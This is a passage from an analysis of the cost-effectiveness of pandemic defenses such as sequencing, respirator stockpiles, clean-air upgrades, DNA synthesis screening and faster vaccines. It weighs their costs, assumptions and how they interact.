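Detecting a pathogen early saves lives only if people act on the warning. Snyder-Beattie expects that a sequencing system costing less than $100 million a year could recognize a new pathogen after about 0.1 percent of people have caught it. If respirators would avert half of the harm when people put them on in time, but the chance of a timely warning is only 10 percent, a stockpile would avert 5 percent of the harm on average. A detection system that raised that chance to 60 percent would increase the harm averted to 30 percent. In a silent pandemic, most of the gain from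 spending $300 million a year on respirators and sequencing would therefore depend on the $100 million for sequencing.

Prevention has some of the most favorable cost-effectiveness estimates, though they rest on some of the weakest evidence. The World Bank calculated that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring human and animal health systems up to minimum standards, and suggested that this would prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. A fifth of $712 billion is $142 billion, at least 40 times the cost. Even a 1 percent reduction would return $2 to $4 per dollar.

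*Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness* (Grilo, 2024) combined the World Bank figures with those for a $20 billion plan to stop animal viruses from reaching people, which might prevent 10 to 50 percent of the harm. Grilo estimated that preparedness averts the loss of one year of healthy life to death or disability for about $420, and that the best global health charities do about four times as much per dollar. A commenter replied that the World Bank figures and those behind the $20 billion plan were, as far as he could tell, "basically made up", and Grilo agreed that they were far from rigorous.

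Preventing natural outbreaks also does little to reduce extinction risk if nearly all of that risk comes from technology. Screening orders for synthetic DNA addresses the technological risk more directly. Its value depends on how many would-be attackers would order from a company that screens and give up when refused, which nobody has measured. At an assumed $100 million a year, screening that stopped 5 percent of extreme attacks would be as cost-effective as a $200 million stockpile that averted 10 percent of the harm from them. Screening would do nothing about a natural outbreak, but when it prevented an attack it would also avoid the lockdown, unlike defenses that work only after an outbreak starts.

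Diplomacy is cheaper still. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three, which cost less than $1 million a year, while the organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that a much larger staff would cost far less than rebuilding the world's health systems. An extra $76 million a year would be worthwhile if it prevented even a tiny share of attacks, but no one knows whether more staff would deter a government with a secret program.

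| Option | Cost | Estimated benefit | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators for 30 million US workers | $90–360 million a year | Depends on the chance of an extreme pandemic | People keep them on for months |
| Clean air in US public buildings | $120–420 billion, once | 30–75% less transmission | Ideal adoption, against weak trial results |
| Spare vaccine factories | $60 billion, then $5 billion a year | Over $500 billion after costs | The vaccine arrives in time |
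| Vaccines within 100 days | About $2 billion a year, plus doses | 8.3 million deaths averted in a repeat of COVID-19 | The money is enough to reach the target |
| Sequencing for early warning | Under $100 million a year | Multiplies the value of other defenses | Governments act on the warning |
| Better health systems | $1.9–3.4 billion a year | 20% fewer pandemics | The 20% |

### Could vaccines become fast enough to win?

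Vaccines would make most physical defenses redundant if they arrived early enough, and they would end an emergency instead of suspending it. Developers got the first COVID-19 vaccines approved within 326 days of the virus's genome being sequenced, a process that used to take years. If that time halved to about 160 days and then again to 80, stockpiling respirators to cover the wait for a vaccine would start to look unnecessary.

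Some vaccines could be ready before an outbreak. Modeling described in CEPI's *New study shows all-in-one coronavirus vaccines could save millions of lives* suggests that a vaccine against a whole group of coronaviruses could contain a slow-spreading coronavirus if health workers quickly immunized each infected person's contacts. It would only slow the outbreak of a fast-spreading virus. If a vaccine tailored to the virus took 250 days, the ready-made one could still cut deaths by more than half in an average upper-middle-income country.

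In the RAND study's fast scenario, half of the vital workforce is infected by day 79, three weeks before a vaccine is approved on day 100. The 2026 modelers assume that factories start to prepare seven weeks before approval and then need 12 weeks to produce their first doses, even when a government has reserved the factories in advance. The first doses would appear around day 133, and factories would reach full production around day 203. Vital workers need only about 32 million doses, so they could be among the first vaccinated, but most of them would already have been exposed.

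To beat passive defenses outright in this scenario, a vaccine would have to reach those workers by about day 60, when roughly 1 percent of them would be infected. Stocks of partly tested vaccines or factories that can switch products within days would help meet that date. But developers would have to skip or shorten the trials that show whether a vaccine is safe and works, and people might refuse it. The 100 days also begin only when someone recognizes the pathogen, which could happen late in a silent pandemic. And developers have failed to make an HIV vaccine in four decades, so even with faster methods they might fail against a pathogen chosen because it is hard to vaccinate against.

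Stockpiling respirators is probably worthwhile even if a vaccine is likely to arrive in time. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that it will, and that respirators would avert half of the deaths if it doesn't. The stockpile then averts 5 percent of the expected deaths. If the yearly chance of the extreme pandemic is 1 in 10,000, each life saved costs $1.2 million, which is still well within what governments pay to save a life.

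The same reply does not work for clean-air upgrades, because they cost much more. If faster vaccines cut the chance of a COVID-sized pandemic by 70 percent, the value of a 30 percent cut in transmission falls from $500 billion to about $150 billion, close to the bottom of the price range for the upgrades. Success with vaccines would therefore be a much better reason to delay equipping every building than to cancel a respirator stockpile.

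### What reverses the ranking

The comparison depends most on which pandemic a planner is worried about. If it is mainly another COVID-19, faster vaccines come first, because they save millions of lives for a few billion dollars a year. Respirators stockpiled for power station workers would do little for the elderly people who made up most of the dead. Those respirators come first if the planner is worried about a disease that could shut down the electricity supply, unless vaccines become several times faster.

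Estimates of how often pandemics occur also vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists cites a chance of 4 to 11 percent or more over 20 years, which is at least 0.2 percent a year. The model with a 27.5 percent chance over ten years implies about 3 percent a year, roughly 15 times as much. Since p is the same for all the defenses against a COVID-sized pandemic, this range hardly affects their ranking, but it determines whether the expensive ones are worth buying. At 0.2 percent a year, clean air in every public building would need to cut infections by at least 30 percent to break even.

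The result also depends on whose lives are counted. Most of the deaths that faster vaccines could have prevented during COVID-19 were in lower-middle-income countries. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the US would gain about $60 billion from its own vaccine program, counting only benefits to Americans, and that the world would gain more than $500 billion from the global program. An American respirator stockpile protects mainly Americans, so a US planner will see it more favorably than a global philanthropist will.

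### Why averages mislead about the next dollar

A plan's average cost-effectiveness can hide parts that are better or worse value. In Grilo's calculation, $19 billion of the $20 billion plan to prevent animal viruses from spreading would go to closing China's wildlife farms. One commenter questioned whether anyone could get the Chinese government to do that. Early detection and control, another item in the plan, would cost $217 million to $279 million a year. A funder could pay for that item alone, and its return could differ from the plan's average.

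Returns also shrink as a program grows. Glennerster and colleagues illustrate this with six COVID-19 vaccine candidates that were in late trials in August 2020. One candidate alone had a 29 percent chance of success. A second raised the chance of at least one success to 48 percent, and all six raised it to 73 percent. The average candidate added 12 percentage points, but the sixth added only 3. The sixth could still be a good investment, because Glennerster and colleagues value the lives that vaccines saved in their first year at more than $18 trillion, and 3 percent of $18 trillion is $540 billion.

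Respirators follow a similar curve. The first million would protect people who run power plants, waterworks and mask factories. Expanding from 16 million workers to 50 million would triple the cost and add workers a country could do without for longer. The 10 million fan-and-filter units that the RAND study recommends for vital workplaces would cost $1 billion at an assumed $100 each, less than 1 percent of the lowest estimate for cleaning the air in all public buildings. Equipping every shop and office might not be worth the cost, but that is not a good reason to reject units for vital workplaces.

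Philanthropists may get the most value from funding research. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that $20 million could pay for a field test of whether germicidal light reduces transmission. That is less than 0.02 percent of the cost of the cheapest upgrade, and the result could show whether the upgrade would gain or lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Defenses that make one another more valuable

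Some defenses reduce the value of others. If a vaccine program and clean air would each avert half of the harm on its own, the two together would avert 75 percent, so whichever is added second contributes only 25 percentage points. Other defenses are more valuable together, such as respirators and early warning in a silent pandemic.

A very fast vaccine makes respirators unnecessary, but a moderately fast one makes them much more likely to succeed. In the fast scenario, if the vaccine takes 130 days, protective equipment has to slow the growth of infections among vital workers by 40 percent to keep half of them healthy. If it takes 100 days, a 21 percent slowdown is enough. Developing the vaccine a month sooner nearly halves the slowdown that respirators and air cleaners have to achieve, which leaves room for masks that leak and workers who take them off to eat.

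The vaccine program also needs the respirators. US planners expect up to 40 percent of workers to stay away from work in an extreme pandemic, and a vaccine factory missing that many staff will not meet a 100-day schedule. A few hundred thousand masks for the people who make vaccines, syringes and vials would cost perhaps $10 million, a small addition to a $60 billion program.

Vaccines of the same type tend to fail together, which gives vaccine investors another reason to fund different kinds of defense. Of the six candidates above, the four with the best individual chances had a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. Replacing one of them with an mRNA vaccine that was less likely to succeed raised that chance to 66 percent. Respirators and vaccines have even less in common, since masks fail when people take them off and vaccines fail when the pathogen evades them or production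 is late. A country that funds both is therefore less likely to be left with nothing that works.
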